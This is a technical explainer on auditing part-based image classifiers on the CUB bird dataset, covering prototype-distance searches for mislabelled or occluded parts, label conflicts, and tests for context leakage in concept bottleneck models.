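The drawn box matters in step 4 because without it, a person sees a sparrow with a clearly visible belly and can't tell that the keypoint is on the tail.

In step 6, the right correction for a hidden belly is "unknown" rather than "no". A concept bottleneck model can handle unknown labels if its training loss gives each label its own weight:

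$$-\sum_i\sum_c \lambda_{i,c}\big[y_{i,c}\log\hat y_{i,c} + (1-y_{i,c})\log(1-\hat y_{i,c})\big]$$

Here $y_{i,c}$ is the label for concept $c$ in image $i$, and $\hat y_{i,c}$ is the probability the model assigns to that concept. Setting $\lambda_{i,c}$ to zero removes the label from training. Saralajew and colleagues use graded weights when they train on CUB's per-image labels. A label counts fully if the annotator was certain, but only a tenth as much if the annotator marked the concept as not observable.

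Only errors that a person has confirmed should be removed before step 7. If the software discarded the ten most distant photographs in every round, it would gradually remove photographs of females and young birds until only the most common plumage was left.

The belly ranking for a species doesn't use the attribute labels, so it can miss wrong ones. A chipping sparrow with a typical belly and the wrong label "red belly" will rank close to the species' prototype. To find it, the software has to average the belly embeddings of all photographs labelled "red belly", whatever the species, and sort those photographs by distance from this red-belly prototype. Bellies that aren't red should then be among the most distant. To find red bellies that lack the label, someone should look at the photographs without it whose bellies are closest to the red-belly prototype.

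### Why a photograph may be distant

| Cause | What the marked photograph shows | Further check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden part | The box is in the right place but contains a branch, wing or water | None needed | Flag the part as not visible and exclude its labels |
| Misplaced keypoint | The belly is visible outside the box | Move the box and recompute the distance | Correct the keypoint |
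| Wrong label | A clear belly that doesn't match the label | Rank the photograph by its other parts | Correct the species or attribute |
| Real variation | A clear belly of the right species, but of another sex, age or plumage | Look for similar birds among the distant images | Keep the photograph and add a prototype |
| Odd lighting | A clear belly with a colour cast or deep shadow | Adjust the colours and recompute the distance | Keep the label |
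| Encoder failure | An ordinary belly | Shift the box slightly, or try another network | Keep the label and distrust the distance |

Wrong species labels are easy to confuse with real variation within a species, since in both cases the image may show a sparrow with an unexpected belly. If the bird belongs to another species, its beak and crown will probably be distant from their prototypes too, and its belly may be close to the other species' belly prototype. But a female may also differ from the male in several parts, so deciding whether the label is wrong may require a field guide.

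The distance is a single number, so it can't identify why an image is far from the prototype, but the difference between the image's embedding and the prototype contains more information. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses such differences in a method called PCX. It describes a prediction by how much each neuron in a layer contributed to it, then subtracts the contributions typical of the class. For one photograph of a flamingo, water contributed more than usual and red colour contributed less.

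A similar subtraction could help distinguish some of the reasons why a belly is distant in the embedding. Extra "twig" in the difference would suggest that a twig is hiding the belly, while a general shift in colour would suggest different lighting. But this works only if people can recognize what the embedding's directions represent, as they can with the concept directions that Roberts and colleagues extracted from clothing photographs.

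Software could check whether the belly is visible, but it would need a similarity threshold that all of an image's patches can fail. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find a concept from its name. It compares each patch of an image with the name and selects the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above that image's average, which is around 7% of them. Since this threshold is relative to the image, some patches will usually pass even if a branch covers the whole belly. This does little harm in *Hide and Seek* because the method first retrieves the 50 images that best match the concept.

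### Counting the hits

Suppose that a species has 60 photographs with the belly flagged as visible, and that the belly is actually hidden in 6 of them. Someone inspects the ten most distant photographs and finds 4 of the 6. *Precision*, the share of inspected photographs that are real cases, and *recall*, the share of real cases found, are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

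The belly is hidden in 6 of the 60 photographs, or 10%, so the ranking has concentrated these cases fourfold. Ten photographs drawn at random would contain one such case on average, and four or more only about 0.5% of the time.

With only 6 hidden bellies to find, ten inspections can reach a precision of at most 60%, and this search reached 40%. The two hidden bellies not yet found are among the remaining 50 photographs, and only further inspection would find them. For a species with no hidden bellies, the same search has a precision of zero but still returns ten photographs, because some photographs are always the most distant, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

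Inspecting ten photographs for each of the 15 parts in each of CUB's 200 species would take 30,000 checks, compared with about 177,000 to inspect every part in every photograph.

Measuring precision only requires inspecting the most distant photographs, but measuring recall also requires knowing how many cases the search missed. An easy way to estimate recall is to plant errors. For example, a tester could move the belly keypoint to the tail in six randomly chosen photographs and count how many of the six are among the ten most distant. The estimate will be too high if real cases, such as a half-covered belly, are subtler than the planted errors.

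### When bad photographs move the prototype

An ordinary prototype is a mean over all the photographs, including the bad ones, so the bad ones pull it towards themselves. Let $g$ be the mean embedding of the good photographs, $b$ the mean of the bad ones and $D$ the distance between the two. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the photographs is bad, the prototype is

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,b$$

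It is $\varepsilon D$ away from the good mean and $(1-\varepsilon)D$ away from the bad one. If the good and bad photographs are equally spread out around their own means, the average squared distance from the prototype is larger for bad photographs than for good ones by

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2D^2 - \varepsilon^2D^2 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,D^2$$

With 6 bad photographs out of 60, the gap is $0.8D^2$. It falls to $0.4D^2$ when 30% are bad and disappears when half are. When more than half are bad, the good photographs are the more distant ones. For example, if a bird usually swims, water hides its belly in most of its photographs. If the annotators marked the belly as visible anyway, the "belly" prototype would mostly represent water, and the photographs with clear bellies would be the most distant.

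A hidden part distorts a prototype more when the prototype is made from only a few photographs. COMET's 5-shot belly prototype averages five photographs, so one with the belly hidden contributes 20% of it, and in the 1-shot setting that photograph would be the entire prototype. A search for errors should therefore use every available photograph of the species, even if the classifier uses only five.

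The median resists this pull as long as most of the photographs are good. For example, ten photographs might have embeddings that consist of a single number, which is 0 for seven good photographs and 10 for three bad ones. The mean is 3, so the good photographs are 3 away from it and the bad ones are 7 away. The median is 0, so the good photographs are 0 away from it and the bad ones are 10 away. But if six of the ten photographs were bad, the median would be 10, and the good photographs would look like the errors.

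Bad photographs pull the mean embedding toward them most when they resemble each other. If one bird's belly is hidden by a leaf, another's by a feeder and a third's by a wing, their embeddings differ from the good ones in different directions. These differences partly cancel in the mean, so each photograph remains far from it. A mistake that annotators repeat is harder to find because it produces many similar images, which pull the mean in the same direction.

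Dreyer and colleagues found repeated mistakes of this kind in ImageNet's training set. Photographs of tigers had the label "tiger cat", buses had the label "passenger car", and leopard lacewing butterflies had the label "lacewing", which is a different insect. PCX can fit several prototypes to each class, and the mislabelled images were common enough to form their own. Dreyer and colleagues discovered them by looking at the prototypes rather than the most distant images. A mislabelled image looks typical if it is close to a prototype made of similar mistakes, so a search for the most distant images can miss it.

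Which images count as distant also depends on the number of prototypes. In the class "carton", Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of outliers that showed cats sitting in cartons. When they increased the number of prototypes, one of the prototypes represented these images. More prototypes would help with a species whose males and females have distinct plumages, since females would no longer fill the end of the ranking. But they could also hide a group of similar errors by giving it a prototype, so anyone checking the labels should also look at the photographs nearest to each prototype.

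### How many labels conflict in CUB

The need for such a search depends on how many labels are wrong. In their October 2026 audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels for the usual 112 concepts with the per-image labels. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs, which leaves about 20 conflicts per photograph.

Uncertain annotators explain little of this. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels with the highest certainty score, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%. They trace the conflicts to three sources:

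- Pose, an obstacle or low resolution can hide a concept that the class-level label marks as present. Wing and tail concepts are often not visible, and agreement is lower for them than for overall colour or size.
- The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females.
- The per-image labels contain mistakes too. In one example, the worker described the body and tail of a bird although only its head is visible.

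In 64–65% of the conflicts, the annotator saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. Hidden parts can't explain these cases, but the majority vote can. Suppose annotators describe a species' belly as white in 45% of the photographs, buff in 35% and grey in 20%. No colour reaches a majority, so the class-level labels give the species no belly colour, and every photograph has a conflict.

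For the 20 conflicts per photograph, these shares imply about 13 concepts that the annotator saw but the class-level label marks as absent, and about 7 that the label marks as present but the annotator didn't see. Hidden parts belong to the smaller group. The most distant images can help to find them, as well as the sexes and plumages that were lost in the vote. But where annotators chose different words for the same colour, as may have happened with white and buff, the bellies look alike and no ranking by appearance will reveal the conflict. Comparing the two sets of labels directly finds all of these disagreements without embeddings, so it makes sense to start there for CUB's attributes. The ranking is more useful for deciding which label is right, and for datasets with only one set of labels.

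Class-level labels also make a concept bottleneck model look better than it is. Each species has its own fixed list of concepts, so a model that recognizes the species can get every concept "right" without detecting any part. The standard model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels had a concept accuracy of 94.8%. A model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would have scored only about 82%, so to score much higher, a model has to predict concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

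Correcting the labels may therefore lower the reported accuracy. The standard model's species accuracy was 72.6% after training on class-level labels, but only 58.2% after training on per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-image labels without the photographs, and the best reached 37.5%. Part of the drop from 72.6% to 58.2% comes from mistakes by individual workers, so carefully checked labels might give higher accuracy than the raw per-image ones. But class-level labels identify the species even when the bird's parts are out of view, and some of the accuracy with those labels depends on that.

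### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong concept labels. They flipped each of CUB's yes/no concept labels with a fixed probability, then trained a concept bottleneck model on the result. The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy when a user corrects every concept score before the model predicts the species.

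| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model still identified most concepts correctly but almost no species. Errors in the concept labels alone did nearly as much harm as errors in both concept and species labels. Correcting every concept for the user's photograph didn't fully repair the model, because the bad labels had also distorted how it combines concepts into a species. Corrections therefore help much more before training than afterwards.

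About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this group. Someone with limited time could start with the parts that matter most for telling the species apart.

We can't directly infer the effect of CUB's own conflicts from these results. Park and colleagues' unflipped labels must be essentially class-level, because no model could reach 99.8% from per-image labels. They therefore already conflict with the annotators on about 18% of pairs, yet the model trained on them identified 74.3% of species correctly. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced this to 50.4%.

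The difference is probably that random errors vary between photographs, while a class-level label repeats the same error for the whole species. A network can learn a consistent error by recognizing the species. Consistent errors may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly while making the explanation false, as when a model predicts the belly colour of a bird whose belly is behind a branch.

Random errors can also ruin a prototype built from attribute labels, especially for rare attributes. Suppose that 10% of birds have a red belly and that 10% of all labels are flipped. Of every 100 photographs, 9 are correctly labelled "red belly" and another 9 are wrongly given that label. Half of the photographs in the prototype are mislabelled, so $1-2\varepsilon$ is zero and distance from the mean no longer separates the errors from the real red bellies.

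### How well distance detects errors

Two studies have measured how well similar methods find unusual images, but neither counted wrong part annotations. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of related ImageNet classes, such as species of cat, and tested whether they could detect images from other classes in the same group, which resembles finding a bird with the wrong species label.

They report the *AUC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing would give 50%. They compared ordinary *activations*, the values the network computes for an image, with each neuron's contribution to the prediction, and averaged the AUC over several layers.

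| Features | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| Contributions to the prediction | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |

In the earlier example, 6 of 60 photographs were bad and ten were inspected. If the scores of good and bad photographs follow bell curves of equal width, ResNet-18's AUC of 78.8% corresponds to finding about 3 bad photographs among the ten. Its AUC of 60.8% corresponds to finding 1.6, hardly better than the one expected by chance.

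This is a reason for caution about part rankings, because embeddings such as COMET's consist of activations. However, later layers gave better results than these averages, and the test used whole images and networks not trained to compare parts. A COMET-style ranking by belly could therefore do considerably better.

Obvious outliers are much easier to detect. Dreyer and colleagues also mixed bird photographs with images from unrelated collections, including indoor scenes and close-ups of textures. For networks trained on CUB, the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype, computed from contributions to the prediction, reached an average AUC of 97.1%. A belly box full of leaves is probably closer to these outliers, so it should be easier to detect than the belly of a similar sparrow species.

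Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, searched for outliers without naming the concepts in advance. Using 1% of ImageNet's training images, they found the directions along which a network's embeddings varied most and kept the directions that mattered for its predictions. They then flagged images that lay unusually far out along these directions. Some of the flagged images were drawings or had very low resolution. One showed both a shovel and a lawn mower, so either label would have been correct.

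The method flagged 23% of the sampled training images. The network classified 90% of these and 93% of the rest correctly, so its error rate was about 1.4 times as high on the flagged images. Its accuracy was 92% on images flagged with a random neuron or direction, so the discovered concepts accounted for only part of the small difference in accuracy. In a separate test on 1,000 validation images, its accuracy was 73% on the flagged images and 78% on the others.

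Those percentages count the network's mistakes, not wrong labels. A network can misclassify a blurred photograph whose label is correct, or reproduce a wrong label it learned in training. The images Graziani and colleagues flagged are therefore worth checking, but the flags don't show how many labels a person would change. In the earlier example, flagging 23% would mean inspecting about 14 of the 60 photographs.

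## Checking that the part embedding describes the part

An embedding labelled "beak" may describe something other than the beak, because information from the background or from other parts can enter it. This is called *context leakage*. It is hard to spot in a ranking because birds of one species have similar heads, bellies and habitats as well as similar beaks. If a beak ranking for the photographer's Field Sparrow returns five more Field Sparrows, their beaks will look alike even if the head, belly or habitat determined the order.

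### How other information gets in

Features pooled at the beak's location can depend on most of the photograph because the network's receptive fields are wide, so the beak's embedding may include information from elsewhere in the image. How much it includes depends on how the network was trained.

Training encourages leakage when concepts always occur together. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using pictures of three playing cards. Their concept bottleneck models had to name the cards and then the poker hand, and a separate method traced each card's score back to the pixels that produced it. When the cards were random, 70–80% of the positive evidence for most cards came from the right card.

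In another version, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts appeared only together. With these labels, the models had no way to tell the two cards apart, and for most concepts the evidence no longer came from the right card. The four of clubs was an exception, probably because it appeared in two types of hand. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than the 99.93% with random cards, so it did not reveal this problem.

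A model can learn one concept in place of another even when the two don't always appear together in training. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated images of simple 3D shapes and controlled how often a ring and a faceted ball appeared together. When they always did, the model learned only the ring properly. On test images where the shapes appeared independently, it was right about the ring 99.5% of the time and about the ball 43.1% of the time. With the full training set, accuracy on the ball began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, and with less data it began to fall at lower correlations.

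In CUB, "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" are among the most strongly correlated concepts, so a "yellow belly" score may depend on the breast. Heidemann and colleagues found that giving extra weight in training to images with only one concept of a correlated pair partly fixes this problem. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the ball from 71.9% to 80.6%. It can't help if the training set has no images that show one concept without the other.

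Class-level labels also reward a model for using information from other parts, because recognizing the species is enough to get every concept right. The model can then predict "yellow wing" as accurately from a distinctive head as from the wing itself. COMET doesn't train on attribute labels, but its training rewards part distances that add up to the right species. If information about the head can reach the wing embedding, using it may lower the training error.

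### Changing the background

The background is the easiest source of leakage to test. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested vectors for more than 50 kinds of object in seven networks, including classifiers and object detectors. As with Local Concept Embeddings, each vector $v$ works as a simple detector. For example, a vector for birds marks location $u$ as "bird" if $v\cdot F(x)_u$ is high enough.

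They replaced backgrounds with photographs of scenes, patchworks of eight pieces cut from such photographs, or artificially generated scenes. To compare individual backgrounds, they pasted the objects onto scene photographs and measured the overlap between the marked region and the true one (their shared area divided by their combined area). The table gives the change in this overlap relative to its average over randomly chosen scenes.

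| Background | "Bird" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | +10.8% | −1.7% |
| Water | +5.4% | −1.1% |
| Road | −2.0% | +2.1% |
| Indoors | −9.0% | +8.4% |
| Machinery | −18.7% | −0.3% |
| Original photograph | +21.2% | +10.6% |

Birds were easier to find in forests and cats were easier to find indoors, which suggests the vectors encoded the animals' usual surroundings. The fall on machinery is weaker evidence because nearly all objects were harder to find there, perhaps because of its busy texture. The gain on the original photographs is also ambiguous, since those pictures have no pasted edges. The overlap falls both when the detector misses part of the bird and when it marks scenery as bird, so these figures don't distinguish between these errors.

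Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new vectors on objects with random backgrounds. If such training removes a vector's weakness, the weakness came from the example photographs; otherwise, the network's own features may be the cause. The new vectors worked better on changed backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original ones. One new background per training image was enough. The results were similar across layers, so a basic check needs only a single late layer.

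All of these concepts were whole objects. A beak covers far fewer cells than a bird, so leakage could be worse for a beak embedding, but it has to be measured. One way is to paste the same bird into several scenes and compare how far its beak embedding $e$ moves with the usual distance between two birds' beaks:

$$r = \frac{\text{mean of } \|e(x_s)-e(x_t)\|}{\text{mean of } \|e(x_s)-e(y_s)\|}$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_t$ show bird $x$ in scenes $s$ and $t$, and $y_s$ shows a different bird in scene $s$. If a new scene moves the embedding by 0.6 on average and a new bird moves it by 1.0, then $r$ is 0.6 and scenery could easily change the ranking. The birds should come from similar species, because very different beaks, such as a sparrow's and a pelican's, would make $r$ misleadingly small.

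Even an $r$ of zero wouldn't rule out leakage from other parts, because the head, wings and belly move with the beak into every new scene.

### Hiding the part

An *occlusion test* hides a region of the image and measures how much a score or ranking changes. If a "grey forehead" score depends on the forehead, it should fall sharply when the forehead is hidden. In an example from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024), removing the bird's whole head lowered this score only from 86.4% to 82.7%. A heat map of the evidence was strongest on the bird's underside. Heidemann and colleagues removed a bird's bill, and their model still confidently predicted three concepts describing the bill. Two of those predictions remained confident when the whole head was removed.

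Each of these examples is a single photograph. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran the test on many images, using models that learn concepts without human concept labels. They blacked out a box around each concept's part and measured what percentage of the score remained. On CUB, 87% and 90% of the score remained for two earlier models.

Jeon and colleagues' own model adds a repair to the training:

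1. The software cuts the photograph into patches, and CLIP rates how well each patch matches the name of each concept, such as "black beak".
2. Each concept has a learned prototype. Only the prototypes of the best-matching concepts can help describe a patch.
3. Comparing the prototypes with the network's features produces a map of where each concept probably is.
4. A penalty makes each concept score depend on the locations that its map highlights.

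The repair fixed only a small part of the problem, since the model still kept 79% of its score after the part was covered. It had little effect on species accuracy, which was 75.2%, compared with 73.2% and 76.5% for the earlier models. The test may be somewhat too harsh, because a black box over a black beak leaves black pixels where the beak was. The repair also relies on CLIP, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge isn't designed to identify such detailed concepts.

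The score may also fall just because the picture is damaged, so the test needs controls. In their CUB audit, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the annotated part, an unrelated part or a random region. They compared two models trained on class-level labels. One is a local model, restricted so that each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The other is a *concept embedding model*, which has both a score and a vector for each concept and predicts the species from the vectors.

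| Region hidden | Fall in score, local model (scale −1 to 1) | Fall in score, concept embedding model (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The lower two rows follow from the differences the audit reports. The columns use different scales, networks and sets of images, so the numbers can only be compared within a column. For the concept embedding model, hiding an unrelated part had 91% of the effect of hiding the named part, so the scores hardly depended on which part was hidden. The local model responded more specifically, but hiding an unrelated part still had 65% of the effect.

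For the local model, the average also doesn't show the large difference between parts. Hiding the head lowered the scores by 0.755, while hiding other parts lowered them by only 0.135.

The same test works for a part ranking. The software hides the beak, computes the "beak" embedding at the same location and sorts the training images again. If most of the original neighbours remain, the beak wasn't the reason for their rank. As a control, the software should hide an equally large region elsewhere on the bird, which should change the list much less. It makes sense to run the test with both a blur and a plain colour, because the network may treat either one as a feature.

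### Locating the peak

A concept score can also be checked by finding where in the image it comes from. The audit's local model gives an exact location, because each score is the best match among many small patches and the software can report which patch matched best. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint, in images 224 pixels wide. They compared training on class-level labels with training on per-image labels.

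| Concept describes | Near the right keypoint, class-level labels | Near the right keypoint, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random point would be close enough to a single keypoint at most 7% of the time. With class-level labels, the results for legs and tails were below 7%. Per-image labels improved the results most for wings and bodies, but made them worse for heads.

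These figures include only photographs in which the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept. The model might have located the part even less accurately when its prediction was wrong. In a stricter test, the winning patch had to be closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a yellow belly for the concept "yellow wing". The model passed 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

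For ordinary networks, the software has to estimate a part's location with a heat map, which is less reliable. Huang and colleagues drew a 90-pixel box around each heat map's peak. Across eight networks, the box from a standard concept bottleneck model contained the right part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. They suspect average pooling is the cause, because it mixes features from every region before the model predicts any concepts.

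The repair replaces the pooling with prototypes that each match the image at one location, and trains the network to keep its features aligned with the corresponding places in the photograph. The rate rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, with no loss of species accuracy on average. One of the added penalties pulls together the locations for concepts about the same part and pushes apart those for different parts. This acts almost directly on what the test measures, so the higher rate might overstate the improvement. However, hiding the relevant parts lowered the repaired model's concept accuracy considerably, which is independent evidence that it relies on them more than before.

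### What a local embedding can still get wrong

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether shrinking the receptive field solves the problem by replacing ResNet-50 with versions of BagNet, a network in which each feature depends only on a small square of the image. They trained each network on class-level concept labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the species from the 112 concept scores alone. This classifier's accuracy shows how much information about the species the scores contain.

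| Network | Area each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

ResNet-50's scores contain far more information about the species than the annotators' per-image labels, which predict it with only 37.5% accuracy. Most of this extra information disappears in networks with smaller receptive fields, though other differences between the networks may explain part of the drop. The smallest receptive field isn't the best one for describing parts, because a very small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern across it.

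When Saralajew and colleagues trained BagNet-33 to predict the species as well as the concepts, the species accuracy obtainable from its scores rose from 42.8% to 55.0%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

BagNet-33 is also the local model from the occlusion and peak tests, where its wing scores usually came from somewhere other than the wing, even though each score depended on only 2% of the image. A small receptive field limits how much of the image one feature can describe, but training determines which patch supplies the score. With class-level labels, that patch is often on the head, because heads differ a lot between species.

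The audit tested scores, not rankings, but its results suggest how often a "wing" ranking would compare two wings. Suppose the software takes each photograph's wing embedding from the patch with the highest wing score. With class-level labels, 21% of these patches are near the wing keypoint. If the locations in different photographs are independent, both patches are near the keypoint in only $0.21^2$, or about 4%, of comparisons. With per-image labels, the figure is $0.39^2$, or about 15%. These figures probably underestimate how often both patches are on the wing, because a wing is large and a patch can be on it without being near the keypoint.

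The embedding could also be a mixture of the two parts. Suppose that it is 70% head and 30% wing, and that their features vary along unrelated directions. A photograph of a bird with the same head but a different wing, at a squared difference of 4, is then at a squared distance of

$$0.3^2 \times 4 = 0.36$$

A bird with the same wing but an equally different head is at

$$0.7^2 \times 4 = 1.96$$

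The "wing" ranking puts the bird with the wrong wing first.

If the wing embedding actually describes the head, the error will usually go unnoticed, because birds with the same head usually belong to the same species and have similar wings. The ranking fails when a typical head appears with an unusual or hidden wing. For example, a bird whose wing is behind a branch still has a typical head, so it can rank close to the prototype, and someone searching the most distant images for hidden wings would miss it. A box around the wing keypoint, as in COMET, prevents the software from choosing a patch on the head, but a wide receptive field can still bring information about the head into the box.

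### Isolating each part

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) try to design the classifier so that leakage can't occur. They work with transformers, where attention mixes information between patches. To find out how much existing classifiers depend on this mixing, they deleted all patches from the input except those of one part at a time.

They also measured leakage by editing the photograph. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for part $n$ in the original photograph. Let $E_n^{\text{only}}$ be its evidence for that part when a plain colour replaces every other region, and $E_n^{\text{without}}$ its evidence when the colour replaces only part $n$. Two ratios then describe the leakage:

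$$\text{change} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n^{\text{only}}-E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n^{\text{without}}|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

The change should be zero if a part's evidence depends only on that part. The remainder should be small because the part is gone. The table shows results on CUB for several classifiers that explain their labels by parts, prototypes or groups of features.

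| Classifier | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with isolated parts | After retraining with isolated parts | Change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% (with full attention) | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% |

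The sudden drops in accuracy overstate how much the classifiers depend on the leaked information, because isolated parts are also unfamiliar inputs. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, but ProtoPNet and ProtoViT did not. The result is also ambiguous when most of a part's evidence remains after the other parts are removed. ProtoViT's evidence changed little whether the other parts or the part itself was removed, so it may not vary much with the image.

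IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier. It works as follows:

1. The software outlines the object and divides it into six coarse parts, using no part annotations.
2. Each part's patches pass through a version of DINOv2 by themselves. The network receives their positions relative to the centre of the part, so it doesn't learn where the part was in the photograph.
3. The last few layers also process each of the 15 possible pairs of parts together, because some species differ in combinations of features.
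4. The classifier compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each species and adds up the results.

If $f_k$ is the embedding of part $k$ and $P_{ck}$ is its prototype for species $c$, the part contributes

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)$$

to the score of that species. Here $s$ is a learned scale and $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area. Pairs have similar terms of their own, and the score is exactly the sum of all these terms. Nothing outside part $k$ can affect $f_k$ once the software has drawn its outline. But the guarantee doesn't cover the outline itself, which the software draws using features of the wider image, or $w_k$, which also depends on the size of the other parts.

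With isolated parts, IsoPartFormer was only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the same design with full attention on collections of birds, aircraft and cars, and its explanations became much more reliable. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from photographs and compared each part's claimed contribution with the actual effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other classifiers, where 1 would mean that the two orders always matched. SOP scored only 0.04 although it has very little leakage, so isolating regions isn't enough to make their reported contributions accurate.

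They also built the classifier in steps. With a frozen network and full attention, removing the other parts changed 8.2% of the evidence for a part (the leakage), and the rank correlation was 0.53. Isolating the parts eliminated the leakage and raised the correlation to 0.85, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning with full attention instead raised the leakage to 20.4% and lowered the correlation to 0.31. Training for accuracy therefore made the network use more information from outside each part, and it may do the same in COMET.

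A swap test by Tomczyk and colleagues comes closest to checking for the problem of the head and the wing. They replaced one part of an object with the same part from another class. On the fine-grained datasets, the term for that part then pointed to the new part's class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts changed by no more than 0.044. A wing embedding that relied on the head would fail this test, because replacing the wing would barely change it.

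The method has practical limits for ranking photographs by beak. The six parts have no names, and a beak may be only a small piece of one of them. A term for a pair of parts doesn't show which of the two mattered. The benefit to people is still uncertain. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people chose the right species from four candidates 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, 40.4% with an ordinary heat map and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer's explanations. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

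### Whether the label depends on the part

An embedding can describe the belly accurately even if the classifier ignores the belly. A part ranking added after training describes the embedding. The ranking helps explain the label only if the classifier uses the part's distance in its decision, or if hiding the part changes the result.

In COMET, the distance to the belly prototype is one of the terms that determine the predicted species. IsoPartFormer uses the similarity between a part and its prototype in the same way, and no other part can affect that similarity. The training photographs shown beside the part are only illustrations, because the decision uses the prototype, not the photographs. If the photographer ranks bellies with DINOv2 but gets the label from a separate classifier, the distances don't affect the label.

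An ordinary ResNet-50 has no belly term, but its average over 49 cells makes it possible to calculate one. If the belly covers $n$ cells with average features $e_{\text{pool}}$, those cells add

$$\frac{n}{49}\,(w_c-w_d)\cdot e_{\text{pool}}$$

to the lead of species $c$ over species $d$, where $w_c$ and $w_d$ are the final layer's weights for the two species. This is an exact account of the cells but not of the belly, because the cells can contain leaked information.

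Suppose Field Sparrow scores 3.0 higher than Chipping Sparrow, and the belly's cells contribute 0.6 of this lead. If blurring the belly lowers the lead only to 2.9, most of the 0.6 didn't depend on the belly. If it lowers the lead to 1.5, the belly also affected cells elsewhere. The label stays the same in both cases, so the tester has to record the lead. Blurring an equally large region elsewhere shows how much of the change comes from damage to the picture in general.

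A predicted label can also depend on a part even when the score named after that part doesn't. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, hiding the annotated part with a blur changed the concept embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, although the concept's score fell by only 0.034. Some of these changes may come from the blur itself, because the audit doesn't report how often blurring the control regions changed the prediction. But the model predicts the species from its internal vectors, which contain information that the scores lack. A classifier given only the scores predicted the species correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the full model.

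It would help the photographer to compare the belly ranking with the effect of hiding the belly. If hiding it barely changes Field Sparrow's lead over Chipping Sparrow, the ranking can still show which training birds have similar bellies, but it gives no reason to think the belly produced the label.
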